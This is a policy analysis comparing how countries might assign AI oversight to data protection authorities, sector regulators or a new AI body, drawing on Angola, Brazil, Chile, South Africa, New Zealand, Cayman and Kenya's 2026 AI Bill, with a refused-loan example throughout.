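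Some governments now want to write AI rules into their data protection statutes. TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* presents this as the continent's main approach, citing a Future of Privacy Forum study that it dates to March 2026. The study supports this less than the headline suggests. Of the seven countries it covers (Nigeria, Kenya, Angola, Ghana, Mauritius, Botswana and Seychelles), only Angola and Ghana propose express rules on AI or automated decisions. Mauritius mainly wants to attract outsourcing work from Europe, while Botswana and Seychelles replaced laws that had worked badly or not at all.

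The Nigerian and Kenyan proposals would still help an AI overseer. One Nigerian bill would make application developers register with the data protection commission and assess the effects of their data processing every year. Kenya is considering whether to require foreign companies to prove local registration before they can register as handlers of personal data, which would give the authority someone in the country to serve legal papers on.

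Angola has gone furthest. In March 2025 its data protection agency opened a consultation on a draft to replace the 2011 law. The draft's section on AI would ban systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities or profile them in a discriminatory way. People could challenge a system's decision, demand an explanation of it and insist that a human take part. Organisations would have to tell users when a service uses AI, unless this is obvious. Another article deals only with credit scoring and is directly relevant to the trader's case.

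Ghana's bill is broader. It would require the results of automated decision-making to be explainable, open to challenge and subject to human oversight in any system that processes personal data, whatever the technology. It would also make personal data the property of the person it describes. Ownership may not protect people, because they can sell property, and a borrower who needs money might sign away her data with the loan application.

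### What Latin American bills propose

Latin American legislatures have considered many AI bills, which disagree about who should enforce them. Saverino and colleagues cover bills from seven countries. The bills that address oversight most directly, or come closest to addressing it, would arrange it as follows.

| Country | Bill | Who would oversee AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2338/2023 | The data protection authority, coordinating sector regulators |
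| Chile | 16821-19 | The new data protection agency, with an advisory council for the science ministry |
| Peru | 07033/2023 | The digital government secretariat under the prime minister's office |
| Ecuador | June 2024 bill | A new national AI authority |
| Argentina | 3161/2023 | A body made up of public officials, with an advisory role |
| Colombia | 154/2024 | Mentions possible agencies but designates none |
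| Uruguay | 1737/2023 | Nobody |

Of the seven bills, only Brazil's and Chile's assign oversight to the data protection authority. The seven are a small part of the region's AI regulation. By July 2026, a database kept by Universidad de los Andes in Colombia had recorded 716 binding rules and bills in 23 countries and territories (Universidad de los Andes, 2026).

Brazil has the most detailed plan, a bill that would create a national system for AI regulation coordinated by the data protection authority, the ANPD. According to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Brazil*, the regulators of finance, health, telecoms and consumer protection would keep responsibility for AI in their own fields. The ANPD would work with them on binding rules for every field, such as what an impact assessment must contain and how firms report serious incidents. It could regulate and punish on its own only where no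 sector regulator exists. It would also receive anonymous complaints, lead audits, accredit private auditors and request details of the systems that public bodies use.

A thinly staffed state could copy this division of labour, but its coordinator would end up doing most of the work itself. In Brazil the ANPD would cover the areas that established regulators do not. In a country where only the central bank and the telecom regulator function, those areas would include health, schools, employment and welfare.

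Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, actively sought the role of overseeing AI, according to Covington's *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024). In its submission on the AI bill, the agency argued that it was a natural choice because the right it protects extends across both public and private life (ANPD, 2024). It had also criticised the idea of a separate AI regulator, whose duties would overlap with its own. The ANPD's enthusiasm proves little, but it does suggest that the agency would not neglect the work, as a reluctant one might.

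The Senate passed Brazil's bill in December 2024, and it has been stuck in the Chamber of Deputies since. The Chamber's president agreed to hold a vote on 27 May 2026, but deputies repeatedly postponed it, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). In July they put it off until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

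The ANPD's role also has a legal problem. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* explains that only the executive can propose laws that create administrative structures. The government therefore had to send Congress a second bill in December 2025 to set up the AI oversight system and name the ANPD as coordinator. Congress still has to merge the two bills. Saverino and colleagues add that Brazil may need a constitutional amendment, since the ANPD's existing authority rests on an amendment about personal data.

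Chile still had no general AI law in July 2026. Its AI bill had passed the Chamber of Deputies and gone to the Senate, according to CADE's *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*. The data protection agency that would enforce the bill was not ready. The law creating the agency was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, but in September the government asked the Senate to postpone that date by a year, as Carey's *Gobierno ingresa proyecto de ley* (2026) reports. Chile is fairly rich and has a capable civil service, so poorer states should expect at least as much trouble setting up a new authority.

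Saverino and colleagues recommend expanding the data protection authority's mandate in large economies with developed institutions, which they say include Brazil, Argentina and Chile. For medium-sized countries they prefer a specialised AI coordination authority that works closely with the data protection authority. This recommendation leaves open how a country that struggles to staff a data protection authority would also staff an AI authority.

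### Harms that data protection law misses

The drafters of Chile's bill justified choosing the data protection authority by saying that every AI system relies on data. That is true, but data protection law covers only personal data. Suppose a program uses satellite images and rainfall records to tell maize farmers when to plant. If its builders trained it in a region with a different rainy season, thousands of farmers might plant two weeks too early and lose their crops. The authority would have no case, because the program need not hold any data about the farmers and makes no decisions about them.

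A medical device is a less obvious example because it does process personal data. A program that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays might store the images securely, use them only with consent, delete them on time, and still miss a third of the cases. The authority could invoke the principle that personal data must be accurate, since a false all-clear is a wrong record about a patient. But this stretches a rule that mostly deals with errors such as wrong addresses and outdated debts, and the authority would need the medical expertise that a telecom regulator lacks. The right against automated decisions would not help if a clinician signs each result. Saverino and colleagues say Chile's agency similarly lacks expertise in product safety and in assessing AI systems.

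Data protection rules can also get in the way of checks for bias. Data minimisation, the rule against collecting unneeded data, could protect the trader's contact list, but it may also lead a cautious lender not to record applicants' sex. Suppose the lender approves 600 of 1,000 men and 460 of 1,000 women. Women's approval rate is 23 percent lower, but without a record of sex, anyone checking can see only that the lender approved 1,060 of 2,000 people. The gap remains, because airtime purchases and mobile-money histories can still differ between men and women.

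A gap of this size is realistic. TechCabal reports that a 2025 audit of ten credit-scoring algorithms in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa found consistent bias against women-led small businesses. One large Nigerian lender approved women's loans at a rate 23 percent lower than men's, even though women had the better repayment record.

The conflict between protecting personal data and testing for discrimination is manageable for sex, which few data protection laws treat as sensitive. An authority could publish guidance saying that such testing is a legitimate reason to record sex, and the fairness principle in most African laws would support this. Ethnicity, religion and health are harder, because the laws usually restrict their use and people have good reason to fear what a government might do with a list. The EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct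 bias, under strict safeguards. A state without an AI act would need to amend its data protection law, or have an outside auditor collect the information from a sample of volunteers and destroy it after the test.

### A narrow mandate that exists

Supporters of the data protection authority can concede that it doesn't cover the maize program and still have a good argument. A law covering every AI system protects nobody until parliament passes it and somebody enforces it. Brazilian lawmakers have been introducing AI bills since 2019 without passing a general AI law, but Brazilians have been able to request reviews of automated decisions since the data protection law took effect in 2020. Morocco, Senegal and Kenya acted against facial recognition and iris scanning without an AI law.

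The argument holds only where the authority is already operating, so Chile's case does not yet support it. It also depends on how much of the harm from AI involves personal data. Decisions about loans, benefits, school places, housing and jobs all do, and these probably include most of the automated decisions that people in poorer countries would want to appeal. But in a farming country, faulty crop advice could do more damage than refused loans. A government that chooses the data protection authority should ask its agriculture ministry and medicines regulator to watch for harms outside the authority's remit.

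Parliament could also widen the authority's mandate beyond personal data, but the authority would then need a new statute and new kinds of specialists, as any other candidate would, and would lose its main advantage. Borrowing expertise may cost less than hiring specialists. South Africa's Information Regulator can issue codes of conduct that an industry body drafts, and Cenfri reports that the Regulator has done so for the banking and credit bureau associations. Firms that write their own rules tend to write lenient ones, so the regulator needs at least one person who can tell which clauses to strike out.

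### The refused loan in Luanda and São Paulo

Kenya's data protection commissioner has issued many decisions against digital lenders, including repeat offenders, so a data protection authority would be familiar with complaints like the trader's. The orders it could make depend on how precisely the law deals with credit.

If Angola's draft law were in force, a woman refused a loan in Luanda would have a fairly specific claim. The lender would need her consent to process her credit data, and she could object to a fully automated evaluation that profiled her negatively. The lender would have to explain the algorithm and the criteria it used. If the refusal resulted from a credit report, it would also have to tell her so, show her the report and identify its source. The data protection authority would not need to understand the model to see that she had received none of this, and it could order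 the lender to supply it.

The lender would probably say that the provider's contract forbids it to explain the score. Angola's draft protects trade secrets where a decision falls under the contract or consent exception, so the agency would have to decide what the lender could explain without revealing them. A list of the main factors that counted against her, such as irregular airtime purchases, would reveal little to a competitor. She doesn't need the exact weights, which would reveal much more.

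In São Paulo, she could request a review and ask for the criteria. If the lender refused to disclose them, citing trade secrecy, the ANPD could audit the scoring for discrimination. The auditors could do much of this without access to the foreign firm's server, because the lender has the applications, scores and outcomes. They would compare approval rates for women and men with similar takings, which is possible only if the applicants' sex was recorded.

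In either city, the authority could also act for borrowers who never complained. If it found that the lender had no need for contact lists, it could order the firm to stop collecting them and delete those it already held. But it could not make the lender grant the loan, and it would have trouble ordering the firm to replace a model just because it was bad at judging market traders. If a lender uses accurate data and explains its criteria clearly but still lends badly, that is a matter for the central bank.

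The authority would also need to word an order for human review carefully, because a loan officer who sees only the score will usually confirm the refusal, and the lender will have complied. The order should require that the officer consider information the model ignored, such as the trader's own record of her daily takings, and have the power to approve the loan.

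## The case for sector ministries and regulators

A central bank can act when a lender explains its criteria clearly but still lends badly. Bank supervisors already compare a bank's predicted losses with its actual losses, and they make banks hold more capital when the predictions prove too low. They can check a scoring model in the same way, by asking the lender what share of its borrowers it expects to default and comparing that with the share that have defaulted a year later.

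Medicines agencies can make a similar claim. A company that wants to sell a diagnostic device usually has to show the agency which patients it tested the device on and how many cases the device missed, and the agency can order a recall if hospitals later report failures. Officials who do this work would know what to ask about the program that misses a third of tuberculosis cases, and they might not need an AI act to keep the program off the market.

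Sector regulators also have leverage over foreign providers. A foreign manufacturer must submit evidence to the agency to get approval to sell a device. Bank supervisors commonly require banks to include a right of inspection in their contracts with outside firms. If the central bank extended that rule to digital lenders, the owner of the trader's scoring model would have to accept inspection to sell to them. A small market may lose some providers as a result.

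In *The CIO's case for South Africa's AI governance model*, Maetsa (2026) argues that AI takes on the risks and duties of whatever sector it enters. If a mine's tremor-monitoring program fails silently, miners may die, whereas a failure in a shop's recommendation program shows a customer the wrong product. Mine inspectors understand this without training in machine learning. Maetsa works at Sasol, a South African energy and chemicals company that several sector regulators inspect, and openly tells other technology managers that firms that engage early will have "disproportionate influence" over what responsible AI means in their industries. Early influence of this kind is also how an industry starts to capture its regulators.

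Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford researcher on the ethics of AI, made a more cautious case for sector regulators to a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He thought they could oversee AI if they had the expertise and money and if lawmakers were willing to reform the rules the regulators enforce. He saw more sense in a general regulator for problems with how organisations collect and reuse data.

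### The Cayman Islands

The sector approach appeals most to very small states. The Cayman Islands have 89,000 people, and Deasey-Weinstein, in *When the framework doesn't fit*, writes that a standalone AI regulator "would be illogical at our scale". Deasey-Weinstein leads the AI work of the government's digital strategy taskforce. The taskforce is instead considering equipping the financial regulator and the Ombudsman, who handles data protection complaints.

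The argument is mostly about fixed costs. An AI regulator needs a head, a lawyer, a few inspectors and someone to run the office, however small the country. If the minimum is fifteen people, the Cayman Islands would have one AI official for every 5,900 people, and a country of 50 million with the same ratio would employ about 8,400. Deasey-Weinstein adds that even Europe is struggling with its model. Only eight of the EU's 27 member states had named a single point of contact for the AI Act when negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay its high-risk rules.

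Cayman is an unusual small state, though. It is rich and lives largely off finance, so its financial regulator, the Cayman Islands Monetary Authority, covers a large part of the economy. The regulator has already published guidance on AI in anti-money-laundering work, *AI in AML*. An island that lives off fishing and tourism would gain much less from relying on its financial regulator. The Cayman government had also not yet chosen between a standalone AI law and amendments to existing laws. According to the Cayman Compass, the premier told members of parliament that the taskforce's report would help the government decide. Even if parliament passes an AI law, it could leave enforcement to the financial regulator and the Ombudsman.

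### What South Africa's draft policy proposed

In 2026, South Africa's government published a plan for overseeing AI, and press accounts conflict over whether it followed the sector model. TechCabal's *South Africa chose flexibility over control in its new AI policy* describes existing regulators overseeing AI in their own fields, helped by coordinating bodies with no binding powers. Maetsa likewise writes that there would be no single AI regulator. But Tech Labari's *South Africa Wants Seven New Agencies to Govern AI* counts seven new institutions without a budget.

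The text that the government published, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), shows that Tech Labari counted correctly. The draft would have set up these bodies:

| Proposed body | Its job |
|---|---|
| National AI Commission, or Office | Coordinate policy and monitor progress |
| AI Ethics Board | Enforce ethical governance on bias, privacy and fairness |
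| AI Regulatory Authority | Monitor compliance, audit systems, issue certificates |
| AI Ombudsperson Office | Let people challenge AI decisions and get redress |
| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate people when liability is unclear |
| National AI Safety Institute | Develop safety science and guidelines |
| Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre | Track how well public services work |

South Africa's draft proposed a new regulator but kept existing ones in charge of their own fields. ICASA, the telecom regulator, would cover AI in digital infrastructure and broadcasting; the Information Regulator, privacy; the Competition Commission, digital markets; and the financial regulators, fintech. The communications department would coordinate a National AI Regulatory Forum to bring them together.

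TechCabal probably missed the new regulator because it published before the official text appeared and was describing an older version, dated October 2024. Its article mentions an AI Advisory Council and a role for the medicines regulator, neither of which is in the published draft. Officials had also been describing a lighter plan. Daily Maverick (2025) reported that an official named Sondlo had ruled out legislation and said each sector would choose from a menu of options.

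The combination would have been hard to run. A bank's credit model would have come under both the financial regulators and the AI Regulatory Authority, and the draft had no rule for settling disagreements between them. The draft provided for the authority to use audits and certificates but did not mention fines. One passage called it a council instead of an authority. The department planned to start designing the institutions and seeking funding in 2026/27, one year before it expected to finish implementing the policy.

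The department published South Africa's draft AI policy on 10 April 2026. The news outlet News24 then found that several of the journal articles cited in the draft were fictitious (ITWeb, *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says at least a tenth of the academic references were fictitious. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April and said the most likely explanation was that nobody had verified AI-generated citations (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that the department could rework the policy (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026).

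South Africa's redraft seems to be returning to the sector model. Under the plan reported in July, the government would supply guidelines and leave each sector to write its own AI strategy (van Rooyen, 2026, *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*). In September, Malatsi committed to putting the new draft before Cabinet by the end of the financial year, in March 2027 (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). That is months later than the government had promised, and public comment will start only afterwards (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). The sector model may not survive Parliament. In late November, a committee was weighing a proposal for a dedicated AI act, and the officials rewriting the policy told its members they had no mandate to brief them (TechCentral, 2026, *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South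 Africa's AI policy*).

The department had proposed to coordinate the other agencies, and the false entries in its reference list cast doubt on its capacity to do so. The delay also strengthens the case for sector regulators, because South Africa's data protection, banking and credit laws have applied to AI throughout. Baker McKenzie expects regulators to judge AI under those existing rules.

### New Zealand's attempt to rely on general competition law

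A government could avoid dividing AI among sectors by choosing an agency whose law already covers nearly every business, such as the competition authority or the consumer authority, which are often the same office. Consumer law might cover the maize program that gave farmers the wrong planting dates. If its makers advertised reliable dates without testing them in that region, the advertisement was misleading, whether or not the program held any personal data. Such agencies can act against very large firms, as Nigeria's consumer commission did with Meta.

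New Zealand tried something similar with telecoms. It opened the market to competition in 1989, sold the state phone company, Telecom, to private investors in 1990, and chose not to create a telecom regulator. The Commerce Act of 1986 already barred dominant firms from using their position to keep rivals out. Courts would apply that rule, and ministers could threaten price controls if Telecom abused its position.

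A new company, Clear Communications, wanted to offer local calls, which meant connecting to Telecom's network, but the two could not agree on a price. Telecom proposed a formula from the American economists William Baumol and Robert Willig. Under it, a rival pays what the connection costs plus the profit Telecom loses when the rival takes the call. Suppose Telecom sells a call for 10 cents and each half costs it 3 cents, which leaves a profit of 4 cents. It would charge Clear 3 + 4 = 7 cents to complete a call, so Clear could undercut Telecom only by carrying its own half for less than 3 cents. The formula keeps out inefficient rivals, as intended, but it also preserves Telecom's 4-cent profit, even if Telecom can earn that much only because it used to be a monopoly.

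New Zealand's High Court accepted Telecom's proposed pricing formula in 1992, and the Court of Appeal rejected it in 1993. In 1994 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, accepted it again, reasoning that a firm without a dominant position would have charged the same. It left ministers to deal with the monopoly profit through price control. The companies still had to negotiate a price, because the courts had decided only whether Telecom's proposal broke the law. In 2001 Parliament created a Telecommunications Commissioner inside the Commerce Commission, the competition authority. The Commission also sued over charges that Telecom introduced for dial-up internet calls in 1999, and lost in the Supreme Court in 2010.

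The pricing dispute has little to do with AI, since few complaints about AI concern what one company charges another for access. But a general prohibition leaves judges to work out technical standards one case at a time. A court applying consumer law to the X-ray program would have to decide how many missed cases are too many, perhaps after hearing only the company's experts. New Zealand had reliable courts and two well-funded companies in the dispute, yet it gave up on the approach after about a decade, and a state with slow courts should expect worse results.

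New Zealand's eventual solution may be more useful to a thinly staffed state than its experiment. The commissioner had specific powers under a dedicated statute but worked inside an agency that already had offices, lawyers and investigators. Parliament could similarly put an AI commissioner inside a consumer authority, but the commissioner would need express power over public bodies because consumer law usually covers only businesses.

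### Sectors without a working regulator

Maetsa's argument depends on a country having mature regulators in every major sector. Maetsa thinks South Africa has them, but a low-income state may have a capable central bank, a small medicines agency that mostly checks paperwork, and little else. TechCabal warns that even in South Africa the financial regulators may enforce the rules rigorously while others lag, and that companies may learn to exploit the weaker ones.

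The agency with the relevant expertise also doesn't always have the legal power to act. An agriculture ministry knows when the rains come, and its field officers would probably be the first to hear that a planting program had misled farmers, so it is a better watchdog for the maize program than any other candidate. But agriculture ministries typically license seed and pesticides, not advice. Although the ministry could warn farmers over the radio, it probably could not order the developer to withdraw the program unless parliament amended its statute.

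Labour inspectors can usually enter a workplace and demand its records, but hiring software rejects applicants before they become employees, and an inspector used to checking wages and safety guards might not know what to look for.

Uneven coverage is better than none, and a government could reasonably start with the central bank and wait to cover other sectors. But this would leave gaps in schools, clinics and welfare offices. These provide the services people are least able to get elsewhere, and they tend to have no regulator apart from the ministry that runs them.

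### Ministries that would judge their own AI

When an education ministry buys a program to assign children to schools, the ministry is the deployer. Under a pure sector model it would also be the regulator, so parents would complain to the office that chose the program.

Robodebt, Australia's welfare debt scheme, shows how badly this can go even in a rich country with strong institutions. The program used simple arithmetic, not AI. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and demanded money back if the result did not match what the person had reported. If someone earned A$13,000 in six months of work and properly claimed benefits for the other six, the program would count A$500 of income in every fortnight, including those when the person earned nothing, and issue a debt.

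Lawyers in the government's social services department advised in 2014 that the method would not be lawful without a change in legislation, but officials went ahead. The scheme continued after an Ombudsman's investigation in 2017 and ended in 2019, when the government conceded a court case. By then it had raised about A$1.7 billion in invalid debts against more than 400,000 people. Australians had legal aid lawyers and a federal court that could hear them within a reasonable time, both of which people in a thin-capacity state might lack.

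South Africa's draft had a milder version of the same conflict. The communications department would have promoted AI, overseen compliance with AI rules and run the forum of regulators. The draft's first expected outcome was greater uptake of AI. A department that ministers judge by uptake has little reason to publicise a failure.

The simplest fix is to have a body outside the ministries oversee public-sector AI. A national auditor is a good candidate, because most countries already have one, it can usually demand government records, and it is used to criticizing ministers. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that six did not meet basic requirements. An auditor can rarely order a ministry to stop using a program, so the statute would also have to let people appeal individual decisions to an ombudsman or tribunal with that power.

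### Coordination between regulators

Many AI systems fall under several regulators at once. Maetsa gives the example of a program that tunes combustion in an energy plant, which would concern the energy regulator, the environment department's air-quality officials and the workplace safety authorities. This overlap is a bigger problem when the provider is foreign. If a lender, a clinic and a school all build on the same general-purpose model, three regulators could each send the same questions to the same company abroad, and the company could ignore each of them separately.

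Governments usually coordinate regulators through a forum, a written agreement or a lead agency. A forum only brings regulators together. The best-known is probably the United Kingdom's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which the competition, data protection and communications regulators founded in 2020 and the financial conduct regulator joined a year later. The members pay for a small shared staff. In 2024 they opened a pilot service that gave companies one joint, informal answer to questions involving more than one regulator. The forum cannot order a member to act, and the regulators of medicines and workplaces do not belong to it. It helps large agencies that already want to cooperate, so it is a poor guide to what a forum could do where each member can spare only two people.

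Regulators can agree in writing, in advance, who takes which complaints and how they share files. In 2002, South Africa's Competition Commission and its communications regulator, ICASA, signed an agreement on handling cases that concerned both. The same year, a group of network service companies complained to the Commission about Telkom, the dominant phone company, and Telkom went to court to argue that the matter belonged to ICASA. The Supreme Court of Appeal decided in the Commission's favour in 2009, and the Competition Tribunal fined Telkom R449 million in 2012, ten years after the complaint. The agreement bound the two regulators, but it could not stop Telkom from contesting which of them had jurisdiction.

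Parliament can prevent some of this delay by creating a lead agency that receives every complaint, passes it to the responsible sector body and deals with foreign providers on behalf of all the sector bodies. Brazil's AI bill would give the data protection authority a role like this. The lead agency needs the power to act when other regulators do not, or it is just another forum. For example, the statute could give the central bank sixty days to open a case and let the lead agency take over if it does not. The statute could also make a decision valid even if a different regulator should have made it, so that companies have less to gain from arguing about jurisdiction.

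A lead agency with these powers begins to resemble a general AI regulator and would need much of the same staff. Like Brazil's coordinator, it would also take on the work of every sector regulator that does not function. The sector model therefore works best where at least three or four regulators can do their own inspections.

### The refused loan in Johannesburg

South Africa's most useful law for the trader is the National Credit Act of 2005, which does not mention AI. It entitles her to ask the lender in writing for the dominant reason it refused her credit. If the refusal was based on a report from a credit bureau, which records people's borrowing, the lender must name the bureau. Lenders may choose their own scoring models, but the Act bans models that sort people statistically on a ground of unfair discrimination under the constitution, such as sex or race.

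The National Credit Regulator enforces the Act and can take lenders to the National Consumer Tribunal. The tribunal can fine a lender up to a tenth of its yearly turnover or R1 million, whichever is more. Discrimination complaints go to the equality courts. The draft AI policy left the National Credit Regulator off its list of forum members, though it included the trade department, which oversees the regulator.

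The lender might reply that the dominant reason was a low score. That would not tell the trader why the score was low, so the regulator would have to make the lender name the factor that lowered it most. The ban on discriminatory models is harder to apply. The lender's model may ignore applicants' sex but rely on airtime purchases, which can differ between men and women, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as discrimination.

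A credit regulator can also test the model in a way other agencies cannot. Some of the people the lender refused will have borrowed elsewhere, and credit bureaus record whether they repaid. Suppose the lender refused 1,000 people, 300 of them got similar loans from other lenders, and 270 of those repaid. If 90 percent of the lender's own customers also repay, its model is not telling good borrowers from bad ones very well, at least among those 300. They are probably better risks than the other 700, since another lender accepted them, so the regulator could not assume the rest would have repaid at the same rate. But the result would be a good reason to demand an explanation, and nobody would need to see the foreign firm's code to get it.

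In countries where the central bank supervises lenders, it could run the same comparison but might not want to. Bank supervisors worry mainly about loans that go bad, so a lender that turns away too many market traders looks safe to them. Parliament would have to make fair access to credit one of the central bank's duties before traders could count on it to run the comparison.

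## The case for a new AI body

The main argument for a new AI body is that it would have no older job to put ahead of overseeing AI. Every existing agency has an older job, which usually comes first. A central bank, for example, judges lenders mainly by their bad loans, because that was its job long before anyone asked it to look at algorithms.

An existing agency would probably neglect AI oversight in favour of work with more visible results. Suppose a telecom regulator hires one statistician to inspect AI systems, and in her second year the government plans a spectrum auction. The finance ministry is counting on the proceeds and the operators are ready to sue over the rules, but nobody outside the agency will notice if she tests a credit model a year late. Most directors would move her to the auction. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when people split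 their time between a task whose results are easy to measure and one whose results are not, rewarding the first draws effort away from the second. AI oversight would be the hard-to-measure task in almost any existing agency because its main result, when it works, is that some harm does not happen. The head of a new AI body would have no other work to report to parliament.

A new statute could also cover AI systems in every field. For example, a program that gives maize farmers the wrong planting dates falls outside data protection law, and agriculture ministries usually have no power over advice, but an AI act could cover it. Farmers, patients and borrowers could all complain to the same office without first working out which law applies. This would save people a wasted journey in places where complaining means a day's travel and lost earnings.

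Supporters also expect a new body to build expertise faster. It could recruit statisticians and engineers from the start, and its inspectors would see systems from several fields, where the same mistakes recur. An inspector who has found that most fraud flags from a welfare agency's software are false, because fraud is rare, will check for the same fault in software that screens for tuberculosis. If the health and welfare ministries have one inspector each, both inspectors have to discover the problem alone. The AI body would still have to borrow clinicians to judge medical systems.

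### What Kenya's bill would create

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, is a detailed attempt to build a new AI body in a country with limited regulatory capacity. The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill explained* reports that its sponsor, Senator Karen Nyamu, argued on the radio in March 2026 that the bill would close gaps in laws whose drafters had not foreseen AI. In February, according to iAfrica, the High Court had issued an order in response to a petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality.

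According to the Parliament of Kenya's digest of the bill, the Public Service Commission, which handles state recruitment, would advertise the post of AI commissioner within seven days of learning of a vacancy. Within 21 days of receiving applications, it would interview candidates and send the President three names in order of merit. The President would nominate one, and Parliament would vote on the nominee. Candidates would need a master's degree, ten years in a relevant field and ten years in management. The term would be five years, renewable once.

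The commissioner would sort AI systems into four levels of risk. The high-risk level covers systems in health care, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. Anyone who builds or uses a high-risk system would have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights before putting it into use, keep its datasets and documentation, and make its decisions explainable. Public bodies would have the same duties as firms. The commissioner would have clearer power over the maize program than any other candidate. Because agriculture is on the high-risk list, the program's makers would have to assess its risks before farmers saw it, and the commissioner could inspect it if they had not.

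The bill does less to give the office an undivided mandate. It lists sixteen functions, one of which (keeping a public register of high-risk systems) appears twice. Besides auditing systems and investigating complaints, the office would run AI literacy programmes across the country, manage sandboxes for new products, do research, advise the county governments, promote fair access to AI infrastructure and write guidelines on retraining workers. A commissioner with a handful of staff could spend a year on school visits and conferences, which are simpler to organise than an audit and look better in an annual report. The new body would then have the problem Holmström and Milgrom describe. A state with few specialists should give the office a much shorter list of functions, perhaps only keeping the register, handling complaints, carrying out inspections and issuing orders.

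The office would get its money from the National Assembly, grants, donations and its own earnings. The commissioner would submit a budget to the Cabinet Secretary (Kenya's term for a minister), who would table it in the Assembly. The state's pay commission would advise on salaries, so the office might struggle to match what banks and phone companies offer a good engineer. Lyla Latif, in the University of Nairobi briefing on the bill, calls the funding "entirely inadequate" and contrasts it with the central bank's budget of billions of shillings. The comparison is a little unfair because a central bank does far more than supervise technology, but the office would have no steady income like a telecom regulator's levy. The data protection unit inside Malawi's telecom regulator worked for more than two years without its own fees because the regulator had other income. A new office without fees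 would have to wait for the Assembly to fund it or find a donor.

### Who could remove the commissioner

Latif is much more positive about independence, which she calls the bill's most important structural contribution. She argues that the bill makes the commissioner's post a State Office under Article 260(q) of the constitution, and that such an office, unlike a directorate inside a ministry, has "genuine insulation from political interference".

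The removal rules make this hard to accept. The President could dismiss the commissioner on the Cabinet Secretary's recommendation for serious violation of the law, gross misconduct, incapacity, incompetence or bankruptcy. Oraro & Company Advocates note that the Cabinet Secretary is the minister for information, communication and technology, whose ministry also promotes the digital industry. Members of the public could seek the commissioner's removal by complaining to the Public Service Commission, which would investigate and report to the same minister. The commissioner would have a right to know the reasons and respond, but the minister would decide whether to recommend dismissal.

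Kenya's constitution reserves real protection against dismissal for a specific list of commissions and independent offices, including the Auditor-General. Article 260(q) does not extend that protection to the commissioner, because it covers any office that an ordinary statute designates as a State Office. To remove the Auditor-General, someone must petition the National Assembly, and if the Assembly agrees, the President must appoint a tribunal and follow its recommendation. The bill's five grounds for dismissal match the constitution's grounds for the listed offices, but the bill requires neither the Assembly's agreement nor a tribunal. One of those grounds, incompetence, is vague, and a minister whom the commissioner had embarrassed could allege it under the bill.

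The Cabinet Secretary would also write the regulations on how to classify systems and on how investigations and appeals work, though only after consulting the commissioner. The commissioner's five-year term would be renewable, so a commissioner in the fourth year would need the government's goodwill to stay on. Kenya's data protection commissioner, by contrast, serves a single six-year term. A parliament that copied the bill could fix most of these problems with two amendments, one to add the tribunal and one to make the term longer and non-renewable. Latif's praise for the appointment process is better justified, since that process is more open than many in Kenya.

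### Why the Senate committee advised against it

The Senate gave the bill its first reading on 2 April 2026 and sent it to its committee on information, communication and technology. The committee took public comments until 5 May (Ngugi 2026, *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*). On 16 October, Ngugi reported that the committee had rejected the bill (2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). On 4 December, Whitehead reported that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with it (2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). The committee had therefore decided by mid-October, and the December story is later coverage of its advice to the full Senate.

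The committee's advice does not settle the matter. In August, Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a page from a group that tracks Kenya's parliament, showed the bill still waiting for its second reading, with no recorded vote. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before Kenya's general election in August 2027. It may also face a constitutional obstacle much like Brazil's. Only the National Assembly can introduce a bill that spends public money, and a Senate bill that creates a salaried office may count as one.

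Ngugi reports that the committee thought the penalties too harsh and the compliance duties too heavy for a young industry, and feared they would drive local developers out. The more serious offences would carry a fine of up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both. The lesser offences would carry a fine of up to 1 million shillings or six months in prison. Directors who knew of an offence and did nothing would also be guilty. Ngugi also mentions fines based on turnover and a separate AI Authority, but neither appears in Parliament's digest.

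Kenya's data protection law caps fines on firms at 5 million shillings or 1 percent of yearly turnover, whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of 20 million shillings therefore risks at most 200,000 shillings under that law but 5 million under the AI bill, while a large bank risks 5 million under both. The committee was right that the bill's penalties would fall hardest on small firms. Parliament could solve this by adding the percentage cap to the bill and reserving prison for people who obstruct an investigation or use someone's likeness to cause harm.

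The record-keeping duties have a similar bias. Latif notes that the bill requires firms to keep records of training data and performance for five years. A Kenyan developer who adapts a free model to recognise crop diseases did not do the original training and has no records of it. Ngugi warned in April that local developers could not meet these duties. The foreign company that trained the model has the records, but the bill's obligations are written for providers with some presence in Kenya, so the burden would fall mainly on local developers. A better rule would require them to document only what they changed, what data they used to change it, and how they tested the result.

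None of this is an objection to having a commissioner. The second reason Whitehead reports, that legislation should wait for a national policy, comes closer, because a policy might choose a different host. Senators had raised the idea of a national policy before the bill's first reading. Mzalendo's *Senate Hansard* (2026) includes a motion from late March to request one on AI from the ICT ministry.

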